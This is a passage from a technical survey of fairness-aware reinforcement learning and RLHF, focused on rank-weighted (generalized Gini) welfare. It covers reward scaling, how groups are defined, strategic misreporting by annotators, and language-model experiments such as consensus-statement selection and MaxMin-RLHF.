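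5. Make actions with positive scores more probable and actions with negative scores less probable, then collect a new batch.

Repeating this moves the policy towards an even split. Near the split, the weights can keep switching between the roads, as they did between nearly tied users in the ranking problem, so the steps have to become smaller.

The batch size affects which objective the update optimizes. If each batch contains one episode, the averages in the first step are that episode's returns, and the larger weight goes to whichever road got the red light. The update then optimizes expected welfare, which favours amber. To maximize the welfare of expected returns, the roads have to be ranked by their average returns over many episodes.

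Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, along these lines. They also adapted DQN, which instead learns to predict the rewards that follow each action and picks the action with the best prediction. With Gini functions, this can lead to the wrong choice, because sorting only the future rewards ignores what the parties already have. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and two parties who have 10 and 0 so far. One action gives 10 to the second party, and another gives 5 to each. On future rewards alone, the first action scores 2 and the second scores 5. With past rewards included, the first scores 10 and the second scores 7.

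### Gains to the worst off and their cost

Siddique, Li and Cao trained one network for many possible Gini weights, so that a user can choose the weights after training. They tested three versions, of which one uses only the current state, one also uses past rewards, and one uses past rewards and randomizes. The simulators modelled sea otters and the abalone they eat, a grid with gold, gems and stones to collect, and a shop that advertises seven products. The baselines were Envelope, GPI-LS and PCN, which learn a set of policies for different trade-offs but do not aim for fairness.

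The Gini methods had the highest welfare in all three simulators, and the randomizing version did best. On the resource grid, that version collected more in total but divided it less equally than the other two. One would expect this, because the function counts every party's gains as well as the gaps between them. The reward and welfare results appear only as charts, so there is no exact figure for what the other parties gave up.

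The comparison also favours the Gini methods because the researchers scored each method over all the policies in its learned set. A set that covers every trade-off must include lopsided policies, which a user who wants fairness would not choose. Still, choosing a single policy from the set may not be enough. At the one-phase crossing, every unequally weighted sum of the two returns is highest when one road always has a green light. A set with one non-random policy for each such weighting has no policy with Gini welfare above 2.5, while tossing a coin between two of its policies scores 5.

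Siddique and colleagues start from a policy already trained to maximize total reward. They leave it unchanged and train a separate network, QFair, to predict how each action will affect welfare. When the system acts, it multiplies the original probability of each action by a factor that increases with QFair's prediction, which they call shaping. An operator can adjust the strength of the shaping without retraining, and setting it to zero restores the original policy.

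The experiments compared shaped policies with ordinary ones and with policies trained on a Gini function from the start. The parties were three types of resource in a maze of four rooms, and four crops that differed in value and regrowth speed in a harvest grid. The table gives average returns over ten training runs for the maze and five for the harvest grid.

| Method | Maze: total | Maze: worst-off party | Harvest: total | Harvest: worst-off party |
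|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, shaped | 296 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO, trained on Gini | 280 | 57 | 483 | 52 |
| A2C | 281 | 0.18 | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C, shaped | 269 | 0.33 | 695 | 0.02 |
| A2C, trained on Gini | 257 | 2.8 | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 286 | 0.31 | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN, shaped | 287 | 0.25 | 639 | 0.22 |
| DQN, trained on Gini | 286 | 0.24 | 619 | 0.05 |

Training PPO on a Gini function raised the worst-off party's return from almost nothing to more than 50 in both environments, but it also lowered the total return. In the maze, the total fell by 3 percent, or about 0.2 units for each unit that the worst-off party gained. In the harvest grid, it fell by 31 percent, or about 4 units for each unit gained. Ordinary PPO had not found the highest possible total in the harvest grid, however, and compared with the 804 that shaped PPO collected there, the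 loss is 40 percent.

With the standard Gini weights, the maze averages give a welfare of about 38 for ordinary PPO, 53 for shaped PPO and 74 for Gini-trained PPO. The harvest figures for the same three methods are about 44, 60 to 65, and 85 to 92. The last two are ranges because the table's source doesn't give separate returns for the two middle crops. Shaping raised welfare, but the worst-off party got almost none of the benefit. In the harvest grid, about 80 of the 104 extra units went to the two middle crops and most of the rest went to the best-off crop.

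A likely reason is that QFair predicts what happens if the system takes one unusual action and then mostly returns to its previous policy. Reaching a neglected crop takes several unusual moves in a row, so the first may look worthless. Shaping worked better with the otters and abalone, where a single action, such as enforcing a poaching ban, directly affects a population. Siddique and colleagues found that, over 20 training runs, the shaped policies produced the highest minimum populations of all the methods and kept the total competitive.

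Training A2C or DQN on a Gini function hardly helped the worst-off party. The right objective is of little use if the learning algorithm never discovers the actions that would help that party. Uneven tuning may partly explain the result, because the researchers tuned the ordinary versions for these environments but took the settings for the Gini versions from the 2020 paper.

### Mandal and Gan's independence axiom

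In these simulators, whoever writes the code decides how many units a melon or an abalone is worth. Doubling the reward for melons could move them up the ranking and reduce their weight, even though nothing had changed in the field. Mandal and Gan propose an axiom that rules this out. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be party $i$'s expected return under policy $\pi$, and let $\tilde V_i$ be its expected return under a different set of reward functions. If

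$$\frac{V_i(\pi_1)}{V_i(\pi_2)} = \frac{\tilde V_i(\tilde\pi_1)}{\tilde V_i(\tilde\pi_2)} \quad\text{for every party } i,$$

then $\pi_1$ must be at least as good as $\pi_2$ in the first case exactly when $\tilde\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\tilde\pi_2$ in the second. Only each party's own ratio between the two policies may count. They call this independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.

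They prove that Gini welfare violates the axiom whatever its weights. Suppose one policy gives A a return of 1 and B a return of 2, and a second gives A 2 and B 1. Any Gini function ranks them equally, because the parties have only swapped returns. If A's rewards are doubled, the first policy gives (2, 2) and the second gives (4, 1). A's return is still twice as high under the second policy and B's is still half as high, so the axiom requires another tie. But with a weight of 3 on the lower return and 1 on the higher, the first policy scores 8 and the second scores 7.

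For general weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the scores after doubling are $2w_1+2w_2$ and $w_1+4w_2$, which are equal only if $w_1 = 2w_2$. In a second example, the two policies give returns of (1, 3) and (3, 1). Tripling A's rewards changes these to (3, 3) and (9, 1), which tie only if $w_1=3w_2$. No weights with a positive $w_1$ satisfy both conditions. The argument extends to more parties if the others have the same high returns under both policies, since A and B then hold the two lowest ranks.

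Mandal and Gan also prove that only the Nash product, or a measure that ranks policies the same way, satisfies this axiom together with strong Pareto, anonymity and a form of continuity. The proof assumes at least four actions in each state. This result is the reinforcement learning counterpart of the earlier result about multiplying each party's utility by its own factor.

The axiom is attractive when nobody knows how one party's units compare with another's, but when the units are comparable, it discards information that a Gini function uses. Combined with anonymity, it implies that doubling one party's return always cancels halving another's. A rise from 1 to 2 cancels a fall from 100 to 50, and a rise from 100 to 200 cancels a fall from 2 to 1. Anyone who objects to the second exchange must reject the axiom for returns measured in a common unit.

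The same paper compares how quickly a system can learn each objective in an unknown environment. Regret is the total welfare lost over $T$ episodes of training compared with always using the best policy. With $n$ parties, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the upper bound on regret is proportional to $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ for Gini welfare and to $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ for the Nash product, apart from logarithmic factors. Most of the difference comes from the objectives' different scales. If each reward is at most 1, Gini welfare can reach $H$ and the Nash product can reach $H^n$. After dividing each bound by that maximum, the bounds differ by a factor of $n$.

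### Rewards learned from simulated teachers

All the methods so far require known rewards for each party. In 2023 Siddique, Abhinav Sinha and Yongcan Cao tried to remove this requirement in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FPbRL, learns a reward for each objective from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, then trains the policy on a generalized Gini function of the learned rewards. Each comparison indicates which behaviour has the higher welfare, so supplying it requires already knowing how well both behaviours serve every party. A simulator can compute this easily, but it is much harder for a person to judge.

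*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has each party, called a "teacher", separately compare short stretches of behaviour by a simulated robot or spacecraft. The system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers and trains a set of policies on differently weighted sums of the models' scores. As the policies improve, it collects more comparisons and updates the rewards attached to past experience.

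The main tests used two scripted teachers. For a running robot, one gave speed a weight of 0.6 and energy saving 0.4, and the other reversed the weights. The researchers compared the results with those of the same system trained on the teachers' true utilities. Even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, learning from comparisons achieved more than 90 percent of the improvement over random behaviour that training on the true utilities did. It also worked fairly well when the researchers randomly flipped up to 15 percent of the answers.

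FPbRL did much worse in these tests. It earned reasonable returns with a robot arm that had to close a drawer, but it never succeeded at the task, and it made no progress in the other three environments. However, the scoring put it at a disadvantage. Adikari and colleagues gave each teacher credit for the policy in the set that served that teacher best. Two policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) to two teachers would score 10 for both, while a compromise worth (6, 6) would score 6 for both. If both teachers have to live with the same policy, the compromise is better under the standard Gini weights, scoring 6 against 2.5 for either of the other policies.

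Adikari and colleagues also tested a Gini function that halves the weight at each rank in place of the weighted sums, and report that the system still learned effectively. As written, however, the formula uses the step-by-step scoring that selected amber at the crossing, because it sorts the teachers' rewards for each action rather than their returns for the episode.

Scripted teachers avoid some of the problems that human teachers would pose. A scripted teacher's utility is a fixed weighted sum of quantities that the simulator measures, so the researchers can check every result against the truth and compare teachers on a common scale, which people's answers don't provide. The default set-up asked each teacher for 3,900 comparisons, which a program can answer without getting tired or changing its mind. Flipping answers at random imitates carelessness, but not a misunderstanding that pushes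 many answers in the same direction. A scripted teacher also has no reason to exaggerate, whereas a person might gain weight under a Gini rule by appearing badly served.

The main version of LEMUR varied the trade-off from one question to the next, so a teacher had to judge one pair with slightly more weight on speed and another with slightly less. Few people could answer such questions reliably. The method still worked, though less well, with ordinary reward models, which do not require this kind of question.

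Adikari and colleagues also ran a small test with two human teachers, who each compared 200 pairs of video clips in less than half an hour. The teachers were the researchers themselves, following written instructions to prefer either fast running or calm, low-effort movement. The resulting policy combined features of both styles. The test shows that people can supply this kind of feedback in a manageable amount of time, but it doesn't show how well the method would represent preferences that people actually hold, or disagreements within a group that shares one reward model.

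## From human feedback to a rank-weighted training objective

Researchers can measure what each party gains from a policy in a simulator, but developers of a language model have only people's answers to questions such as which of two responses is better. Before they can train on a rank-weighted function, they have to turn those answers into a reward for each group, put the rewards on a common scale, and decide which groups to include.

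### What comparisons leave unknown

Most developers link rewards to answers with the Bradley-Terry model. If a group's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, the model gives the probability that a member prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Only the difference between a group's rewards for two responses affects how well the rewards fit its comparisons, so adding the same constant to all of its rewards fits equally well. Suppose $y_1$ is worth (1, 4) to two groups and $y_2$ is worth (3, 1). With a weight of 3/4 on the lower reward and 1/4 on the higher one, $y_1$ wins 1.75 to 1.5. If we add 3 to the second group's rewards, the responses are worth (1, 7) and (3, 4), and $y_2$ wins 3.25 to 2.5. We can't determine from the comparison data which version is right.

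Collecting more comparisons doesn't determine the constant. The method in *ResponseRank* (2025) also learns how strong each preference is, but it still leaves the constant undetermined. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because people normally compare responses to the same prompt. This doesn't affect ordinary training on one shared reward, since a constant raises every response's score equally. But the constant matters when a function has to decide which group is worse off, as the earlier table of invariances implies.

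The unit of reward is also doubtful. A reward gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model means people pick the response with the higher reward 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. The model therefore measures how consistently people choose, and they may choose inconsistently because they care little or because they are reading quickly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that without further assumptions, different mixtures of reward, attention and habit can explain the same comparisons. For example, if people choose concise answers out of habit, the model gives those answers a higher reward.

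Carelessness in one group's feedback can change which response scores higher. Suppose one response is worth 2 to the first group and 5 to the second, and another is worth 3 to each, measured from an agreed zero. With a weight of 3/4 on the lower reward and 1/4 on the higher, the second response wins by 3 to 2.75. If carelessness halves the second group's fitted rewards, the first response wins by 2.125 to 1.875.

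A group's reward model also pools its members' answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that learning from pooled comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. This count doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in which a response is better than a fallback by 1 for 70 percent of people and worse by, say, 10 for the other 30 percent. The average difference is −2.3, but people choose the response about 51 percent of the time, so the fitted difference in reward is positive.

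Their remedy is to fit only which response people choose more often, not how much more often. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, this cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 percent to 8 percent. The method recovers the order of the average utilities if individuals differ from the average symmetrically. But a Gini function also needs the sizes of the gains to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

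### Choosing a zero and a unit

Developers can remove the unknown constant by measuring each group's gain over a reference model, usually the model they started from:

$$u_i(\pi) = \text{average of } r_i \text{ under } \pi \;-\; \text{average of } r_i \text{ under } \pi_0.$$

The constant appears in both averages and cancels, even if it varies by prompt, as long as both averages use the same prompts. But fairness is then judged by gains over the starting model. If one group's true utility rises from 1 to 3 and another's from 8 to 9, the second group counts as worse off because it gained less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead measures gains over choosing at random between two options. This avoids favouring the starting model, but a group's standing then depends on which options the developers offered.

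Aouad and colleagues instead assume that some fallback is worth zero to everyone. For a chatbot, this could be a refusal to answer. But a refusal may matter little to a curious reader and leave someone with an urgent medical question much worse off, and setting both values to zero ignores that difference.

A third method gives each group's worst response a score of 0 and its best a score of 1, which fixes the unit as well as the zero. It treats the full distance from worst to best as equally important for every group, even one that barely cares which response is chosen. In the first example, $y_1$ becomes (0, 1) and $y_2$ becomes (1, 0), so the two responses tie. They would tie for any original rewards, as long as the groups disagreed.

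The range also depends on responses that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a third response, worth 1 to the first group and −5 to the second. The first group's scores for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are still 0 and 1, but the second group's become 1 and 0.67, because both responses look good to that group compared with the third. Now $y_2$ wins by 0.75 to 0.25.

Developers could also ask for ratings. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) calculated a group's welfare from its members' ratings of how much they agreed with each statement. Ratings have a zero and a unit, but people may use the scale differently, and someone who avoids its ends will appear moderately satisfied with everything.

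All of these choices fit the comparison data equally well, so the data can't justify choosing one over another. Developers could at least train or evaluate a model under several of them and report where the results differ.

### Turning welfare into a reward

Once the developers have chosen a scale, let $J_i(\pi)$ be group $i$'s average reward under policy $\pi$, taken over prompts and responses. The rank-weighted version of the usual training objective is

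$$\max_\pi\; W\big(J(\pi)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

As shown earlier, $W$ is the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the groups. Let $\mathcal{A}$ contain those assignments and every average of them. The objective then becomes

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\Big[\text{average of }\sum_i\alpha_i r_i(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big].$$

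For any fixed $\alpha$, the expression in brackets is the ordinary training objective with a single reward, $\sum_i \alpha_i r_i$. The expression is linear in $\alpha$, and the penalty makes it concave in the policy. Mixing two policies also gives another policy, so by a standard minimax theorem, we can swap the maximum and minimum without changing the result.

It follows that there is a pair $(\pi^*,\alpha^*)$ in which $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the weights $\alpha^*$, and $\alpha^*$ gives the lowest weighted sum for $\pi^*$. Rank-weighted training is therefore ordinary training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the right weights. If $\lambda$ is positive, only one policy is best for those weights:

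$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i\alpha_i^*\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

The developers can't know $\alpha^*$ in advance, because it depends on how well the finished policy serves each group. But they can look for it during training with a small change to the policy-gradient update described earlier. After each batch, they move the weights slightly towards the groups with the lowest averages, staying within $\mathcal{A}$, instead of reassigning the rank weights. They gradually shrink the steps until the policy and the weights settle.

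If the groups end up at different levels, the weights settle at the original rank weights. If some groups tie, their weights can settle at any weighted average of the rank weights they would get under their possible orders.

The minimax argument covers all possible policies, whereas training adjusts the parameters of a neural network. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, so training may stop at a worse solution. *Algorithmic Impact* addresses a similar difficulty by describing models by their effects on people's choices, because welfare is linear in those effects but not in the parameters. This simplifies the analysis, but developers still must find a network that produces the chosen effects.

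### Two groups and two responses

Suppose response a gives two groups rewards of (1, 0) and response b gives them (0, 0.6). The weights are 2/3 for the worse-off group and 1/3 for the better-off one, and for now there is no penalty. If the policy chooses a with probability $p$, the groups' average rewards are $p$ and $0.6(1-p)$.

Below $p = 0.375$, the first group is worse off, and raising $p$ by 0.1 adds about 0.047 to welfare. Above 0.375, the second group is worse off, and the same increase lowers welfare by about 0.007. The best policy therefore chooses a with probability 0.375, which gives each group 0.375.

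The training weights must give a and b the same weighted reward, because with any other fixed weights, ordinary training would settle on only one response. That requires $\alpha_1\cdot 1=\alpha_2\cdot 0.6$, and since the weights add up to one, they are 0.375 and 0.625. Both lie between 1/3 and 2/3, as they should. (The first weight equals the probability of a only because each response helps just one group.) Even with these weights, every mixture of a and b has the same weighted reward, so the developers have to track the groups' averages to find the right mixture.

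The penalty removes this ambiguity. Suppose the starting model chooses a and b equally often. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best policy still chooses a with probability 0.375, but the weights are about 0.34 and 0.66, and it is the only policy that is best for those weights. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model, so it chooses a about 42 percent of the time. The weights are then exactly 1/3 and 2/3, and the groups get 0.42 and 0.35, an inequality that the welfare function alone would remove.

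Scoring each response separately leads to a different policy. Response a scores $\tfrac13\cdot 1=0.33$ and b scores $\tfrac13\cdot 0.6=0.2$, so without the penalty the system always chooses a. The second group gets nothing, and the welfare of the groups' averages is 0.33 instead of 0.375.

The result also depends on where utility is set to zero. If utility means gain over the starting model, which chooses a and b equally often, any change hurts one group, and its loss outweighs the other's gain. The best policy is then to keep the even split, which leaves the groups at 0.5 and 0.3. Rescaling each group's utilities to run from zero to one also leads to an even split, because b becomes worth (0, 1).

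### Axioms for combining rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use six axioms to choose a way of combining rewards. The axioms are close to those behind the Gini functions, but they include full separability and require verdicts to stay the same only when everyone's reward changes by the same amount. Park and colleagues use the exponential family introduced earlier, which ranges from the minimum through the average to the maximum. The half of the family that favours the better off violates one of the axioms, Pigou-Dalton, because evening out (0, 2) to (1, 1) lowers the score.

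Separability rules out unequal Gini weights when there are at least three groups, but it doesn't solve the problem of the unknown constant. In the exponential function with $a = 0.5$, adding 3 to one group's rewards has the same effect on the ranking as cutting that group's weight to 22 percent of its original value. Park and colleagues subtract a reference reward during training, but in this part of their work they do so after combining the individual rewards. This cancels a constant added to everyone's rewards, but not one added to a single person's.

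Their method also combines the rewards for each response first and averages over responses afterwards. In the example with a and b, the best policy under every function in their family except the minimum, which scores both responses at 0, would always choose a, as it did when the Gini function scored responses separately. They chose this order deliberately, and it makes training simpler because the combined score is an ordinary reward. But a policy that alternates between helping two groups then scores no better than its individual responses.

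### How much data each party needs

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply the welfare function to the parties' average rewards instead. They ask how many comparisons developers need for the sum, the Nash product and maximin when each comparison is labeled with the party it came from.

Their opening example shows why labels are needed. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons give all three the same score, so a small imbalance in the sample could lead the developers to choose A or C. With a separate reward for each half, maximin and the Nash product rank B first because it gives both halves 0.5. Unequal Gini weights also rank B above A and C, although tossing a coin between A and C would also give each half 0.5 on average.

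Their method has two steps. It first estimates all the parties' rewards together, assuming that everyone judges responses by the same few underlying features but weights those features differently. It then considers every set of rewards that the data leave plausible and chooses the policy whose welfare is highest in the worst of these cases. With high probability, the welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

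$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(k^2+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{q}\Big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ is the number of parties, $d$ is the number of measured features, $k$ is the number of underlying ones, and $q$ is the probability that the bound fails. $C$ is larger if the comparisons cover the best policy's responses poorly. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. Sharing information between parties helps because the term containing $d$ shrinks as their number grows.

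The same bound holds for all three welfare functions, so in this model protecting the worst-off party needs no more data than maximizing the average. Zhong and colleagues do not analyse Gini functions, but their argument should extend to these functions too. If each party's estimated average reward is within 0.1 of its true value, so is the estimated Gini welfare, because the weights are positive and add up to one.

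The guarantees assume that the zero point of the rewards is already known. Zhong and colleagues add the same positive constant to every party's reward and acknowledge that changing it may change the best policy. This can happen with the Nash product but not with a Gini function. With a Gini function, adding constants can change the best policy only if they differ between parties, and Zhong and colleagues' model assumes they do not.

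They also consider only policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. In the example with a and b, such a policy can't mix its responses to a single prompt. But if eight equally common prompts all offered this choice, it could answer three with a and five with b, giving both groups an average of 0.375.

In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues compared their method with fitting one pooled reward. The pooled versions fell well short of the best Nash welfare no matter how many comparisons they used. This was true even when every party had equal influence on the pool, so correcting for unequal numbers of comparisons does not replace keeping the parties separate. The simulated data matched the method's assumptions.

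A group may prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can represent such preferences. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' margins of preference and look for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats. This method produces no utilities by which to rank the parties, so rank weights cannot be used with it.

### Who counts as a party

Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties as given, but that list can decide the outcome under a rank-weighted function. In the first example, $y_1$ is worth (1, 4) to two groups and $y_2$ is worth (3, 1), and $y_1$ wins under the standard Gini weights. Splitting the first group into two identical halves and counting each as a party changes the weights to 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Then $y_1$ scores 12/9 and $y_2$ scores 17/9, so $y_2$ wins even though no person's reward has changed.

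Weighting groups by their share of the population prevents this. Sort the groups from worst off to best off, and let $S_k$ be the share of people in the first $k$ groups. Group $k$ then gets a weight of

$$(1-S_{k-1})^{\delta}-(1-S_k)^{\delta},$$

with $S_0=0$. This is the earlier rule for populations of different sizes, applied as if everyone in a group had the group's average reward. Splitting a group into identical parts no longer matters, because the parts share its old weight.

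Counting groups by size gives small minorities much less influence. Suppose a worse-off group makes up 5 percent of users and everyone else forms a second group. If the two groups count equally, their standard Gini weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so a gain of 1 for the minority outweighs a loss of up to 3 for the majority. If they count by size, the minority's weight is 0.0975, and the same gain outweighs a loss of only about 0.11. Counting groups equally suits a decision between communities that each have a claim as a community, while counting them by size suits a decision between individuals. A developer has to choose between the two on moral grounds.

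Averages also hide inequality within groups. Suppose four equally common kinds of user get these rewards:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 6 | 2 |
| Old | 2 | 6 |

Grouping by age or by region gives averages of 4 and 4, so the Gini welfare is 4 either way. It is 3 if the four kinds of user are treated as separate groups. With size weights, merging groups can never lower the score, because it replaces different rewards with their average. A developer could therefore make a model look fairer by reporting broader groups.

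Software can also form the groups. Park and colleagues sort people into clusters whose members give similar answers, and fit one reward to each cluster. More clusters describe people more accurately but leave less data for each, so they treat the number of clusters as a statistical trade-off. If each cluster counts as one party in a Gini function, the number of clusters also affects how much protection each person gets. Weighting clusters by size would reduce this effect.

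The annotators who give feedback may not represent the people the model affects. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts an election, in which a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate, with human feedback, in which each evaluator sees only a few responses and there is no guarantee about which evaluators judge which responses. Each group's size weight should therefore be based on its share of the people who will use the model, not on its number of annotators.

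A related problem is that uncertainty about rewards can change which group counts as worse off. Suppose two groups have estimated rewards of 3 and 3.5, with margins of error of 0.2 and 1. A cautious method like that of Zhong and colleagues would subtract the margins to get 2.8 and 2.5, so the second group would count as worse off and get the larger weight. This may be a sensible precaution, but it gives priority to the group that supplied less information.

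### Appearing badly served

A rule that favours the worse off gives people a reason to look worse off than they are. In the example with a and b, suppose the developers use direct ratings and the second group lowers all its ratings by 0.2. The policy now chooses a only 25 percent of the time. The second group's true average rises from 0.375 to 0.45, and the first group's falls to 0.25. If the second group lowers its ratings by 0.6, the policy never chooses a.

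Lowering every rating equally changes no comparison, so this lie has no effect when groups report comparisons instead of ratings. Measuring gains over a reference model or using a zero-to-one range also cancels it. But a group can still understate how much it likes a compromise. If we add a response c worth 0.7 to both groups, and let b be worth 1 to the second group, all scores already run from zero to one. With honest reports, the policy always chooses c. If the second group claims that c is worth only 0.5, the policy chooses b one time in six. That group's true average rises to 0.75, and the first group's falls to 0.58. A larger exaggeration can backfire. If the second group claims that c is worthless, the policy splits evenly between a and b, and both groups get 0.5.

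Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators report probabilities instead of picking a winner. One person favours the first of two answers by 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second by 80 to 20. The pooling rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer and rescales these to add up to one. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets a third of the probability. The first person can move the pooled result to exactly 60 to 40 by claiming about 87 to 13, however many others there are.

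Park and colleagues' solution is to charge each annotator the amount by which their report increases everyone else's total dissatisfaction with the result. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others report. The proof assumes that dissatisfaction has a known formula and that people trade it against money at a fixed rate. It also depends on minimizing total dissatisfaction, so it does not carry over to a rank-weighted objective. Charging people for their opinions would also be hard to introduce, and they suggest taxes or adjusted payments to annotators.

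Dai and Fleisig consider strategic reporting a less pressing problem for reward models than for elections, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule, not a single winner. They expect poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases to cause trouble more often. Zhong and colleagues assume honest answers, but they cite later work by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like theirs can be manipulated. Dai and Fleisig's point is convincing for a single annotator, who has little influence on a large dataset, but less so for an organized group that supplies all the data for its own reward model.

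### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators hold stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. Even honest answers can mislead, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot, influenced by the wording. In tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

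Under rank weights, the damage from a group's inconsistent answers depends on where the group ranks. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 1, and one of three groups answers at random, so its fitted reward is the same for every response. If the developers measure gains over a reference model, this group's gain is always zero. When the other two groups both gain, the random group is the worst off and gets the largest weight. The others keep weights of 3 and 1, as if there were only two groups, but their rewards count for less against the penalty for leaving the starting model. Under maximin, training would have nothing to improve. If the flat reward falls between the other two, their weights are 5 and 1, so the random answers change how the policy trades one group's interests against the other's.

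Filtering out inconsistent annotators does not catch people who consistently understand the question differently. For instance, one group may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The two groups' rewards then measure different things, so ranking the groups by reward makes little sense. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question in such cases.

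A judge's failure to choose between two options can also be informative. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a judge call two options incomparable, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. Developers usually discard such answers. Keeping them makes it possible to learn a separate reward for each objective, but the comparisons then leave more about the rewards unknown than an added constant. A rank-weighted function over groups still needs one number per group, so somebody must decide how each group weighs speed against safety.

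The reward model may be unable to represent what people want. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. If length is the only feature, such a reward must favour either the longest or the shortest response, even if everyone prefers one of medium length. They also cite Luise Ge and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a linear reward fitted in the standard way can score a response above one that every annotator prefers to it, even when a different linear reward would respect every unanimous preference.

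The strong Pareto property of a Gini function therefore applies to the fitted rewards, but not necessarily to people's actual preferences. If every group's reward model makes the same mistake about a unanimous preference, the welfare function will repeat it. Nasipuri and colleagues enforce unanimous and majority preferences by adding a small correction to each response's reward. These corrections exist only for responses in the data, so they also developed a version that reduces the errors of the reward's linear part, which can score new responses. On data from real annotators, this version violated unanimous and majority preferences about 16 percent less often than the standard method.

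Only the unanimity condition fits naturally with rank weights. If two of three groups gain slightly from a response and the third loses heavily, the majority condition requires the developers to rank it higher, while a Gini function may rank it lower.

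## Experiments with language models

Training a language model on a rank-weighted function needs only a small change to the usual method, but none of the studies discussed here used a generalized Gini function with unequal, positive weights, even as a baseline. They used the average of the groups' rewards, maximin, or something close to a power or exponential function. Their results are still relevant to rank weights because the average and maximin are the two extremes of the Gini family.

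### Choosing among consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* describes a DeepMind experiment that applied several welfare functions to the same system. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to choose a draft. The group members then rated their agreement with the chosen draft on a seven-point scale.

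The main version picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. These drafts received higher mean and lowest ratings from the group than a single unselected draft from the same model. In about half of the rounds, group members started on opposite sides of the question, and in 41 percent of those, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

A separate test compared statements picked to maximize the average, the Nash product or the minimum of predicted agreement. If the choice of function mattered, each function's statements should have scored highest when that function was applied to the actual ratings, but none did. The only statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction, with higher minimum ratings for statements picked by the average than for those picked by the minimum. The researchers suggest that picking by the average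 had already raised the lowest ratings, which left little for the other functions to improve.

The researchers trained the reward model only on pairs of statements rated by the same person, which leaves the zero point of each person's reward unknown. This may also have contributed. Suppose two people's true agreement is 6 and 3 with draft X, and 5 and 5 with draft Y. If the predictions for the first person are all 4 points too low, X becomes (2, 3) and Y becomes (1, 5). Maximizing the minimum then selects X, even though Y has the higher true minimum, while maximizing the average still selects Y. A Gini function could make the same mistake as the minimum.

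Excluding members had a clearer effect than changing the welfare function. When the system drafted a statement from only some members' opinions, the excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the included members did, but rated the statement's quality almost the same.

### Maximin with two groups

The DeepMind system used welfare functions to choose among finished drafts. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead trained the language model itself to serve the worst-off group. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. If one reward model is fitted to the pooled comparisons of groups that judge responses differently, the resulting policy must fall short of the policy that would be best for a given group. The minimum shortfall is larger for groups that have more distinctive preferences or supply a smaller share of the comparisons.

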